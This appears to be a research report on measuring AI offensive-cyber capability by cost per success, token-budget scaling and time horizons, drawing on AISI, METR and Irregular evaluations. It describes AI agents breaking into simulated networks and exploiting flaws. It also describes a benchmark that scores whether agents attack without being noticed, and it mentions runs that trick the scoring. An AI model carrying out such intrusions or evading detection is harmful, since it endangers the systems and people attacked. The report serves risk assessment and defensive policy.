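# Cost and Speed Compared with Human Experts as a Measure of Dangerous AI Capability

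## What capability tests measure and what a success rate leaves out

A dangerous-capability test checks whether an AI model can do something harmful, such as breaking into a computer network or helping someone make a biological weapon. AI developers and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) run these tests on new models. They usually report a success rate, the percentage of attempts in which the model completed the task. A developer or government can use the result as a warning indicator, a measurement it tracks because crossing a set value should prompt safeguards or a decision.

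A low success rate can hide a practical capability. Suppose a model completes a simulated break-in in 1% of attempts, and each attempt costs $1. Someone who keeps trying will spend about $100 on average before one works, which many criminals can afford. This example comes from *When Success Rates Mislead* by Irregular, a cybersecurity firm that builds such tests. Irregular proposes reporting the average cost of a success next to the success rate. Soon after OpenAI released GPT-5.2, the firm observed that system cards (the reports that developers publish with new models) mostly gave success rates and little or nothing on cost. It named two exceptions, the cards for GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

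### How a test runs

A language model by itself only produces text. To test it as an agent, evaluators connect it to a scaffold, software that runs the model's commands on a computer, returns the results and prompts the model for its next step. They put the agent in a closed environment with a task and a token budget, which limits how much text the model may read and write in one attempt. An attempt ends when the agent succeeds, fails or uses up the budget. Because a model's output varies between attempts, evaluators run the same task several times.

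METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the research non-profit measures what AI agents can do. Staff first try the model on a small practice set of tasks to choose a scaffold and remove spurious causes of failure. They then launch six independent attempts at every task in a larger set, roughly 1,000 in all. Afterwards they look for attempts that tricked the scoring without doing the work, and check that the model had enough tokens. In principle the attempts take about a day, but with restarts and human review the whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

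Tests of hacking ability have become more lifelike. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* describes a shift over two years from multiple-choice questions to capture-the-flag exercises and then to cyber ranges. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the agent attacks a small system with a deliberate weakness to retrieve a hidden string of text, the flag. Scoring is simple because the agent either finds the flag or does not. AISI's set has 95 such tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The harder ones require skills such as reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code) and developing exploits (programs or methods that take advantage of software flaws).

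A cyber range is a simulated computer network built for testing attacks from start to finish. One of AISI's ranges, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines, and a full attack on it has 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack, according to *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The network had no active defenders, and the agents started with access to it.

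Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. If a model succeeds three times in ten, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 7% to 65%. A model with a true rate of 1% would fail all ten attempts about 90% of the time, so a test of that size would probably miss the $100 break-in.

A model's ability to complete a task also doesn't establish how much risk it poses. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) points out that a risk assessment normally identifies a hazard, estimates how often it will occur and works out the consequences. A benchmark identifies the hazard but provides only part of the information needed to estimate its frequency. Cost and speed also affect frequency, since people will presumably attempt a $100 attack more often than a $100,000 one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, already advises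 that the threat model behind a test should state the tools, skills and resources that an attack requires. Those resources include money, which a success rate does not measure.

### From tokens to dollars

Models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and providers charge by the token. Input tokens, which the model reads, cost less than output tokens, which it writes. In July 2026 Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for its model Claude Fable 5. Financial Express' *Claude Fable 5’s access to be limited from today* (2026) describes a developer who gives the model 150,000 tokens of code and documentation to audit and gets 15,000 tokens back. The input costs $1.50 and the output $0.75, for a total of $2.25. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Anthropic priced the newer Claude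 Fable 5.2 at $8 and $40 in November. At those prices, the same job would cost $1.80.

Agents use far more than this, because the model rereads its whole history at every step. Take an agent that adds 2,000 tokens to its history per step. After 100 steps the history is 200,000 tokens long, but the model has read about 10 million tokens in total, which costs about $80 at the November input price. The actual bill would be lower, because providers charge less for text they have stored from an earlier step. The money spent running a trained model, rather than training it, is called inference cost. Inference costs add up in ordinary work too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the median researcher's use of AI at the company at $2,400 a day in October 2026, at list prices.

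A token budget is therefore also a spending limit. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task in the tests it uses to compare models over time, and up to 100 million on its cyber ranges. At Fable 5.2's list prices, with no discount for stored text, 2.5 million tokens would cost between $20 (all input) and $100 (all output), and 100 million would cost between $800 and $4,000.

Models with similar scores can differ widely in price. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* compares Fable 5 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on an index that combines ten tests. Fable 5 scored 5.7% higher, but running all ten tests cost $9,940 with Fable 5 and $4,970 with Opus 4.8.

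### The time horizon

One widely used measure already brings skilled people into the result. The time horizon is the human expert time of the tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Human expert time is how long a skilled person needs, or how long evaluators estimate that such a person needs. For most of its tasks, METR pays professionals with about five years of experience on average to work as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then fits a curve to each model's results, which can be written as

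p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a human expert time t, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is shorter, at h divided by 4^(1/β). If β is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of four hours has an 80% horizon of one hour.

A four-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent works on them. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A 50% horizon is an average, and the chance of success can vary widely between tasks of that length. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on around a third, always failed on around a third and had mixed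 results on the rest. This matters a great deal for cost, because paying for extra attempts can produce a success on a task with mixed results but wastes money on a task where the model fails every time.

In May 2026 AISI estimated from METR's results that the 80% horizon on software tasks had doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024. Growth at that pace strains the tests. By that month METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), said in November that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

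But the numbers depend heavily on the type of task. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed only 46% of its own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Unlike much real work, test tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria.

Statistical work also suggests reading the scale with caution. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would move the horizons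 by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, so the trend looks more reliable than any single horizon estimate.

A time horizon grades tasks by how many hours they take humans. Its main limitation for this report is that it leaves out how much the agent spent and how long it took.

### Whether, at what price and how fast

A single score thus doesn't separate whether a system can do a task at all from what each success costs and how much clock time (the real time that passes while an agent works) it takes. In AISI's tests, GPT-5.5 took roughly 10 minutes to solve a reverse-engineering puzzle rated at 12 hours for a human expert, according to *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*. A table of success rates would count that the same as a solution that took all night. Greater speed can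 also cost more. Franzen notes that Anthropic sells a fast mode for Fable 5.2 that produces tokens up to 2.5 times as quickly, at double the price.

The Google DeepMind paper *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways AI can make attacks worse. Capability uplift means that more people can carry out a sophisticated attack, because the AI supplies skills they lack. Throughput uplift means that attacks can happen more often and faster, even if the attackers could already carry them out.

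Researchers can measure capability uplift by giving some participants access to AI and comparing them with the rest. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* did this with models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. On the easiest of three simulated attacks, AI raised novices' completion rate by 18 percentage points. Most of the effects were not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks with or without AI. Today's models are far stronger, so the study is more useful as an example of the method than as evidence of current danger.

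A model with modest skills can still provide throughput uplift. Rodriguez and colleagues tested an early 2025 model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11 of 50 challenges. They concluded that AI at that stage mainly added speed and scale to attacks. This could still be serious, because many defences rely on the assumption that sophisticated attacks need rare expertise and a lot of time, which limits how many targets anyone can go after. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* calls this attacker scarcity. It is hard to tell from a success rate alone whether that assumption still holds.

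The danger can grow while the success rate stays the same, which is a reason for warning indicators to also record the dollars and hours that each success takes, compared with what a skilled person would need. If a new model succeeds as often as the old one at a hundredth of the price, an attack that used to cost $100,000 costs $1,000, and many more people can pay for it. Rodriguez and colleagues go further and argue that the primary risk from advanced AI in this field is a collapse in the cost of attacks. Comparing the AI with human experts would show whether it is cheaper or faster than the alternative an attacker already has.

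The main argument against measuring cost is that a first success matters however much it cost. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Claude Mythos had, on its own, found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws for which no fix exists yet) in every major operating system and web browser. A government has reason to act on such a result before anyone has worked out the price per exploit, and a high price is little comfort when the likely attacker is a state. The firm Irregular accepts much of this argument. It treats the step from no successes to one as a probable capability threshold in its own right, and it concedes that cost may matter less than reliability when an attacker has a single well-guarded target, because one failed attempt can alert the defenders and close off the route.

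## Expected cost per success: the formula and its limits

Irregular proposes measuring expected cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If an evaluator makes 200 attempts at $5 each and four succeed, the total is $1,000 and the cost per success is $250. The total includes failed attempts because an attacker has to pay for them too.

### Deriving the formula

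Call the average cost of an attempt c and the success rate p. In n attempts, an evaluator spends about nc and gets about np successes. Dividing one by the other gives

expected cost per success = c / p

This is also the average amount that someone will spend if they keep trying until an attempt works. Let N be the average number of attempts they need. They make at least one attempt, and with probability 1 − p it fails, leaving another N attempts on average. So N = 1 + (1 − p)N, which gives N = 1/p. At a success rate of 2%, the average is 50 attempts. This assumes that attempts are independent, meaning that a failure does not change the chance of success next time.

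Successful and failed attempts usually cost different amounts. An agent stops when it reaches its goal, while an agent that is failing often continues until it hits its limit. Write s for the average cost of a successful attempt and f for that of a failed one. Each success comes after (1 − p)/p failures on average, so

expected cost per success = s + f(1 − p)/p

The two formulas give the same answer because c is the weighted average ps + (1 − p)f. The longer one makes it easier to see that when p is small, nearly all the money goes on failures.

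The table adds two rows calculated from figures that Irregular published for a leading model on two of its challenges. One challenge involved a misused encryption scheme, and the other required the model to move through a network and exploit a known flaw.

| | Encryption challenge | Network challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 1.7% | 4.16% |
| Average cost of an attempt | $3.81 | $40.18 |
| Average cost of a successful attempt | $2.87 | $7.15 |
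| Average cost of a failed attempt (calculated) | $3.83 | $41.61 |
| Expected cost per success | $224 | $965 |
| Budget for a 95% chance of success (calculated) | $667 | $2,853 |

Dividing $3.81 by 0.017 gives $224, and dividing $40.18 by 0.0416 gives about $965 for the network challenge. The network challenge looks easier by success rate, but each success costs more than four times as much. Part of the difference arises because Irregular allowed the model up to 1,000 steps per attempt on the network challenge and only 100 on the other. A cost per success therefore applies only to the limit used in the test. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same amount to the success rate, so changing the limit changes both c and p.

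The cost of a successful attempt excludes spending on failed attempts, so it can be far lower than the cost per success. On the network challenge it was $7.15, less than a hundredth of the cost per success. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, at equal token prices, successful runs were substantially cheaper with that OpenAI model than with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That comparison also leaves out failed runs. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so its cost per success was probably lower too, unless its failed attempts were much more expensive.

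### The spread around the average

The chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. On the encryption challenge, about half of attackers would succeed within 41 attempts, for $156 or less. After 59 attempts, at the expected cost of about $225, 36% would still have no success. An attacker who wants a 95% chance of success needs a budget for about 175 attempts, or $667. When p is small, this budget is about three times the expected cost.

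*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) proposes the same ratio for language models in general and acknowledges that it does not capture variance. A model that succeeds every time at $224 per attempt has the same expected cost per success as the 1.7% model. But an attacker with exactly $224 is certain to succeed with the reliable model and has slightly less than a two in three chance with the other.

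The spread matters much less to someone who wants many successes. A hundred successes on challenges like this one would cost about $22,400, with a standard deviation of about 10%. The average therefore predicts what a large criminal operation would pay fairly well, but not what a single break-in would cost.

The estimate of p is also uncertain. Suppose a rate of 1.7% came from 2 successes in 118 attempts. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 0.2% to 6%. At $3.81 an attempt, the cost per success could be anywhere from about $64 to about $1,850. An evaluator who publishes "$224" without the number of successes gives a false impression of precision.

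### When no attempt succeeds

If a model has no successes, the formula divides by zero. Erol and colleagues set the cost to infinity in this case and treat the task as infeasible for the model. That is correct if the true success rate is zero, but a limited number of failed attempts can't prove that it is. They ran each model eight times per problem. A model that solves a problem 30% of the time will fail all eight attempts about 6% of the time, and would then get an infinite cost.

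A lower bound is more informative. If the true success rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. For large n, this equals 5% when p is about 3/n, so with 95% confidence the true rate is no higher than about 3/n. At a cost of c per attempt, the cost per success is then at least about nc/3, a third of the total spent.

After $10,000 of failed attempts, an evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that a success costs at least about $3,300 on average. After many failed attempts costing $2 in total, the bound is only 67 cents. A table of success rates would show 0% for both, so Irregular asks evaluators who report an unsolved task to state how much they spent before stopping, including money spent on tools and human help for the model.

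Evaluators also need to report the number of attempts and the limit on each. A thousand attempts at $10 each cost the same as ten at $1,000 each, but the thousand short attempts provide little evidence of whether the model would succeed if it could work for longer.

A low success rate on a single try can also hide a lot of capability. In a review of capability metrics, METR quotes results for AlphaCode, an early DeepMind programming system that solved close to 0% of problems with one try each, over 15% with 1,000 tries and over 30% with a million.

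### Cost-of-pass and the human alternative

Erol and colleagues call c/p the cost-of-pass. They calculate it separately for each problem and call the lowest figure available, whether from a model or a human expert, the frontier cost-of-pass. A problem that no model can solve still gets a finite cost, because an expert can solve it. They estimate expert costs from typical pay and time, at up to $20 for a problem from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition, and $58 for a graduate-level science question. They assume that a qualified expert always succeeds.

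Their results for OpenAI's o3-mini, a model from early 2025, show why it matters to calculate the cost problem by problem. On the 2024 AIME, an attempt cost about 2 cents and was right 77% of the time. Dividing these averages gives less than 3 cents per correct answer. But the frontier cost with o3-mini and a human expert was $2.03 per problem. If o3-mini never solved three of the competition's 30 problems, an expert would have to do those for $20 each, which would add $2 to the average. Nearly all of the frontier cost would then come from those three problems, and the 3-cent figure doesn't include the cost of solving them.

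Published security results can also give costs per success that leave out the tasks a model failed. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 gives average costs per success from Irregular's tests of $10.80 for finding and exploiting flaws, $3.70 for simulated network attacks and $12.90 for avoiding detection. These figures assume GPT-5's prices and cover only solved challenges. The later card for GPT-5.2-Codex gives $5.90, $32.80 and $17.90, again for solved challenges only, and also excludes the easy ones. Irregular also ran GPT-5.2-Codex on CyScenarioBench, a set of longer, multi-stage attack scenarios. The model solved none of them, and the card gives no cost for them. A reader who looked only at the dollar figures could conclude that a network attack costs about $33, even though the cost of completing the most realistic scenarios in the evaluation is unknown.

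Averaging over solved challenges also distorts comparisons between models. Suppose an older model solves ten challenges at $5 each, and a newer one solves the same ten at $4 each, plus five harder ones at $50 each. The newer model is better in every respect, but its average cost per success is about $19, so the average would move in the wrong direction for a warning indicator.

This makes some of Irregular's comparisons hard to interpret. *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that GPT-5.5 solved more CyScenarioBench challenges than GPT-5.4, at a lower cost per success. That is clear progress, since solving harder challenges would tend to raise the average. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost per success was similar to GPT-5.5's or slightly higher. This could mean that costs stopped falling, or that the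 newer model solved some challenges that were more expensive. Reporting the cost of each challenge, including the amount spent on unsolved ones, would distinguish between these explanations.

### What retrying assumes

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and have the same chance of success. This is reasonable when a model starts over on one fixed test, but less so when p is an average over many targets. Suppose a model attacks 100 targets at $4 an attempt and succeeds 2% of the time overall. It might have a 2% chance against each target, or it might always succeed against two of them and never against the other 98. The expected cost per success is $200 in both cases, which is the right figure for an attacker who tries each target once. But an attacker who wants to get into one particular target will spend about $200 on average in the first case, and will most likely fail in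 the second however much they spend.

An attacker could also give each new agent notes on what the last one tried, which would raise the chance of success over time and bring the expected cost per success below c/p.

The formula also assumes that the attacker can tell for free which attempt worked. This is true in a capture-the-flag exercise, where the flag confirms success, but in other tasks someone may have to check. If a person spent three minutes checking each attempt on the encryption challenge, at $100 an hour, each attempt would cost another $5 and the expected cost per success would rise from $224 to $518. METR recommends that spending figures include all such costs.

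Extra attempts may stop helping when there is no reliable way to check the answers. METR cites work by Brown and colleagues, who found that without an automatic check, common methods of picking the best answer from a batch stop improving after several hundred samples. The batch may contain a correct answer that nobody can identify.

In an extreme example, Erol and colleagues set up a small model to guess at random on multiple-choice science questions. Its cost-of-pass was about $0.0002, while the lowest figure for any of the ten models tested normally was $8.07, including the cost of experts. The random guesser is useless because a person who doesn't know the answer can't tell which guess was right. Erol and colleagues suggest excluding such models, charging for failed attempts or requiring several successes in a row. The last option is very strict on unreliable models, because a model with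 a 1.7% success rate has about a 0.03% chance of succeeding twice in two attempts.

Finally, the formula assumes that a failed attempt leaves the target as it was. Irregular argues that this is often true of cyberattacks. A failed attempt may go unnoticed among ordinary traffic, and even if someone notices, it is hard to establish who was responsible. But suppose that each failure has a probability q of alerting defenders who then close the route. The chance of ever succeeding is

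p / (p + (1 − p)q)

If each attempt has a 1.7% chance of success and each failure has a 5% chance of being discovered, the chance of succeeding before discovery is 26%, however much money is spent. With a 50% success rate and the same chance of discovery, it is 95%.

### Which successes count

A test usually counts an attempt as successful if the agent reaches its goal, however it got there. A real attacker may also need to stay unnoticed. *StealthBench* (Dawson and Wood, 2026) ran eight models on 14 simulated tasks and had a panel of three AI models judge whether each agent had worked discreetly and without needless damage. It then compared the cost per solved task with the cost per solved task that the panel judged clean.

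Counting only clean successes raised the cost per success from $0.31 to $0.54 for GLM 5.2 and from $1.12 to $2.05 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also changed the order of some models. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra per solved task ($0.53 against $0.60) but more expensive per clean one ($0.87 against $0.71). On one task, agents reached the goal in 70% of attempts, but the panel judged none of them clean. The cost per clean success on that task therefore has no upper bound, although the ordinary cost per success is low.

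These figures roughly estimate the cost of an undetected attack. No human defenders watched for the agents, and all three judges were also among the eight models under test. The judges agreed unanimously on 88% of attempts, but models can share blind spots. The agents also weren't told to stay unnoticed, so an agent told to be discreet might succeed undetected at a lower cost. The costs per success exclude the $62.30 spent on judging, about 18% of the evaluation's total cost, though an attacker would also have to pay for some form of checking.

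### Whose costs, and how many tries

The c in the formula is what the evaluator paid, and Irregular points out that attackers' costs may differ. A skilled group that invests in its own tools could pay less per attempt, while an amateur who can't reproduce the evaluator's setup could pay more. Defences and monitoring on live systems, which most tests lack, would also raise the cost. Irregular suggests allowing a margin for attackers with better or cheaper agents. This makes sense for a warning indicator, since overestimating attackers' costs could delay safeguards. Irregular also suggests publishing token counts next to dollar amounts so that readers can update the figures when prices change.

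Irregular also limits the measure to groups with modest resources that attack many systems and need only occasional success. It concedes that the measure does not fit a state attacking one well-guarded system. Such a state may get only a few tries, whatever its budget.

Two agents can have almost the same expected cost per success even if one succeeds 1.7% of the time at $3.81 an attempt and the other succeeds 60% of the time at $135 an attempt. If the attacker can make only five attempts before the defenders react, the cheap agent has an 8% chance of succeeding at least once and the expensive one has a 99% chance, so a state would pay the higher price per attempt.

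METR points out that raising reliability from 95% to 100% can be worth far more than raising it from 40% to 45%. But the second improvement reduces cost per success more. At $10 an attempt, it saves $2.78 per success, compared with 53 cents for the first.

It is less clear whether unreliable agents are good enough for attacks on many targets. Irregular thinks that attackers with many targets can make up for a low success rate with volume. OpenAI took a stricter view. It judged that GPT-5.2-Codex fell short of its "High" level of cyber capability because the model lacked consistency, and argued that even occasional mistakes, if they follow a consistent pattern, are incompatible with operations at scale. OpenAI measures success on the first try partly because defenders look for repeated attempts.

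The disagreement is about whether a failure at one target makes the next one harder. If organisations don't share what they detect, attempts at different targets are independent and c/p is about right. If a security company sees the same failed attack at 50 customers and blocks it for all of them, the success rate falls as the campaign goes on, and later successes cost more than the estimate from the test.

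## How the spending limit changes the result

A test with a single spending limit can miss a capability entirely. An agent that needs 12 million tokens to break into a system will fail every time if the limit is 10 million. A capability curve avoids this problem by plotting a model's success rate against the budget for each attempt.

Evaluators can use one set of attempts to estimate the success rate at many spending limits. They set a high token limit, record how many tokens each agent had used when it succeeded, and count how many of those successes would have fitted within each lower limit. If the success rate is still rising at the highest limit, the final score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. The method assumes that agents work the same way whatever the limit, which would not be true of an agent that paces itself to fit its budget.

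### Larger budgets in hacking tests

For older models, a low limit usually made little difference. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that all the models it covered did better with more tokens, but that most levelled off far below their limits.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) describes a change in models released in November 2025. AISI and Irregular each ran some of their private hacking tasks with unusually high limits of 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI and 1,000 steps at Irregular. A model can't hold that much text at once, so the agents used compaction, which condenses the older parts of their history.

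The recent models made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. They solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The roughly constant gain from each doubling of the budget can be written as

F(b) ≈ a + g log₂(b)

where g is that gain and a is a constant. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, so g is about 5.4 percentage points. The next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt, and the 5.4 after that another 100 million.

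These attempts were still cheap. AISI's cost around $10 on average and less than $60 at most. Irregular's average costs ranged from under $1 on easier challenges to $20 on most hard ones, with a few approaching $100. AISI cautions that the samples were large enough to show the effect but too small to give precise success rates.

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found a similar effect on cyber ranges, where it compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The person running the agent needed no particular technical skill to get this improvement, so an attacker could get it by paying for more tokens.

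### Where the curves flatten

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) looked at whether the same is true outside hacking. They tested three successive models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks. They also used AISI's existing data on two hacking benchmarks, which covered up to ten models.

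Each model attempted every task five times in each of two conditions. In one, it was told whether each answer it submitted was correct, and in the other, only that the answer had been saved. In both, it could keep submitting answers until it ran out of tokens or began repeating itself. In the hacking tests, the models were always told whether they had succeeded.

The table shows the average gain from raising the budget beyond what published tests usually allow. A model is "still improving" if its score at the highest budget was rising by at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens.

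| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Highest budget tested | Gain in points | Models still improving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | All 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | Some |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | Mostly newer ones |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1 or 2 of 6 |
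| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | None |
| Capture-the-flag tasks (hacking) | – | 50 million | – | All 10 |
| The Last Ones (cyber range) | – | 100 million | – | 3 of 5 |

The gain on TerminalBench looks small because the usual budget was already close to the highest one tested. At the same rate of improvement, a tenfold increase in the budget would add about nine points. The FrontierMath figure is very uncertain because it comes from only 12 tasks.

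A curve can also flatten for opposite reasons. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5's curve seems to have levelled off because the model could get no further, while Claude Mythos Preview's seems to have levelled off because the model was already completing most of the attack.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* suggests that extra spending helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit. This is possible in hacking but not in much medical work, so a budget large enough for one kind of dangerous capability may be too small for another.

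McFadyen and colleagues also distinguished three ways that newer models improve. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two attempts. Reliability is how often it succeeds on those tasks, and efficiency is how few output tokens it needs. Reach improved on all six benchmarks in this analysis, which left out The Last Ones. Reliability improved on all except HealthBench, but efficiency improved on only four.

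Reach, reliability and efficiency all affect the cost per success. Greater reach gives a finite cost to previously unsolved tasks, greater reliability means fewer failures to pay for, and greater efficiency makes each success cheaper. On the capture-the-flag tasks, newer models improved on average in all three ways. However, AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

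### Why cost per success falls and then rises

The cost per success is lowest when the spending limit is neither very low nor very high. With a very low limit, nearly every attempt ends before the agent can finish, so the evaluator pays for many failures and gets few successes. With a very high limit, most of the extra money goes to agents that have made a fatal mistake or can't solve the task at all.

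The table gives an invented example of 100 attempts at one task. It assumes that when agents succeed between two spending limits, their average spending is halfway between those limits.

| Limit per attempt | Successes | Total spent | Cost per success | Cost of each extra success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 2 | $199 | $100 | – |
| $5 | 10 | $481 | $48 | $35 |
| $10 | 20 | $906 | $45 | $43 |
| $20 | 26 | $1,676 | $64 | $128 |
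| $50 | 30 | $3,836 | $128 | $540 |

Raising the limit from $5 to $10 costs another $425 and produces ten more successes, at about $43 each. This is less than the previous average of $48, so the average falls. Raising it again to $20 produces extra successes at $128 each, so the average rises. The lowest cost per success is at the limit where an extra success costs the same as the average one. If b is in dollars and F′(b) is the slope of the capability curve, that extra success costs

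(1 − F(b)) / F′(b)

When success grows with the logarithm of the budget, the gain from each extra dollar halves each time the budget doubles. Each additional success therefore costs more than the last, and the average cost per success eventually rises. AISI and Irregular found that this average fell and then rose on their difficult challenges, and AISI recommends calculating it at several spending limits to find the lowest value.

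*Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) reports that a model with a budget of 115,000 output tokens completed only 1 of 48 construction tasks, because it usually used up the budget before writing anything. With twice the budget, it completed 32 of 62, and the energy used per solved task fell by a factor of 8 to 14 across the two computer set-ups tested.

The later rise is partly due to agents lacking a fact they need. *Where Should a Stuck Agent Spend Its Next Tokens?* (2026) compared giving stuck agents more computation with giving them the missing information. For GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, extra computation raised the success rate by about one percentage point or less, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Supplying the missing information raised it by at least six percentage points.

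An attacker can choose whichever spending limit gives the lowest cost, so the lowest point on the curve is the most relevant cost for a warning indicator. But testing only at that limit can understate what the model can do. In the invented example, an evaluator who tested only at $10 would miss a third of the successes available at $50, and might record a harder task as impossible.

### One long attempt or many short ones

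A fixed sum can pay for one long attempt or several short ones. If a total budget B is split equally between k independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − F(B/k))^k

At the success rates in the invented example, a total budget of $50 buys one $50 attempt with a 30% chance of success, five $10 attempts with a 67% chance of at least one success, or twenty-five $2 attempts with a 40% chance. The $10 limit gives the best chance of the three and also has the lowest cost per success.

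Some tasks can't be split this way. No model that AISI tested completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so thirty attempts of 1 million tokens each would all have failed.

McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten short ones using the same total number of tokens. At the highest budgets, one long attempt solved 42% of questions on Humanity's Last Exam, while ten short attempts solved 61%. On TerminalBench the shares were 66% and 72%, and short attempts were better only once the total budget reached 5 to 10 million tokens. A task counted as solved if any of the ten answers was right, so the results for short attempts apply only if someone can recognise the right answer.

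Newer models gained less from splitting the budget. Claude Opus 4.6 solved fewer TerminalBench tasks with ten short attempts than with one long one. A test made up of many short attempts may therefore underestimate new models in particular.

In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) worked out when an agent should start over. They gave four agents up to 100 million tokens on open-ended programming and research problems, where every solution gets a score. They rated the best solution at each budget on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning.

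Long sessions can be compared with repeated fresh attempts. If one person makes n attempts and another makes m, every attempt is equally likely to be the best, so the odds that the first person has the best one are n to m. Ten times as many attempts are therefore worth 400 Elo points. Long sessions improved faster than this at first, but more slowly by the largest budgets. Starting again becomes better than continuing when a session's rate of improvement falls below that of fresh attempts.

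On a packing puzzle, this rule meant dividing 100 million tokens among three sessions. The three sessions scored 264 points higher than one long session, which corresponds to winning about 82% of comparisons, and 355 points higher than ten short ones, which corresponds to winning about 89%. The problems did not involve hacking, but the result suggests that tests should include medium-length attempts as well as long and short ones.

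### How the limit can delay a warning

AISI tracks a time horizon for hacking at an 80% success rate, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. It timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. In February 2026, it estimated that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from its November 2025 estimate of eight months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted.

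Raising the limit to 50 million tokens increased the best models' time horizon from about 2 hours to 14, according to AISI. The trend for models released over the previous year was also about 60% steeper with the higher limit. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives doubling times of 40 to 50 days at the higher limit and 67 to 91 days at the lower one.

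Suppose a government plans to act when the horizon reaches eight hours. With 2.5 million tokens, the best models are at two hours, so reaching eight would take two more doublings, or about four and a half to six months. With 50 million tokens, they are already past eight hours.

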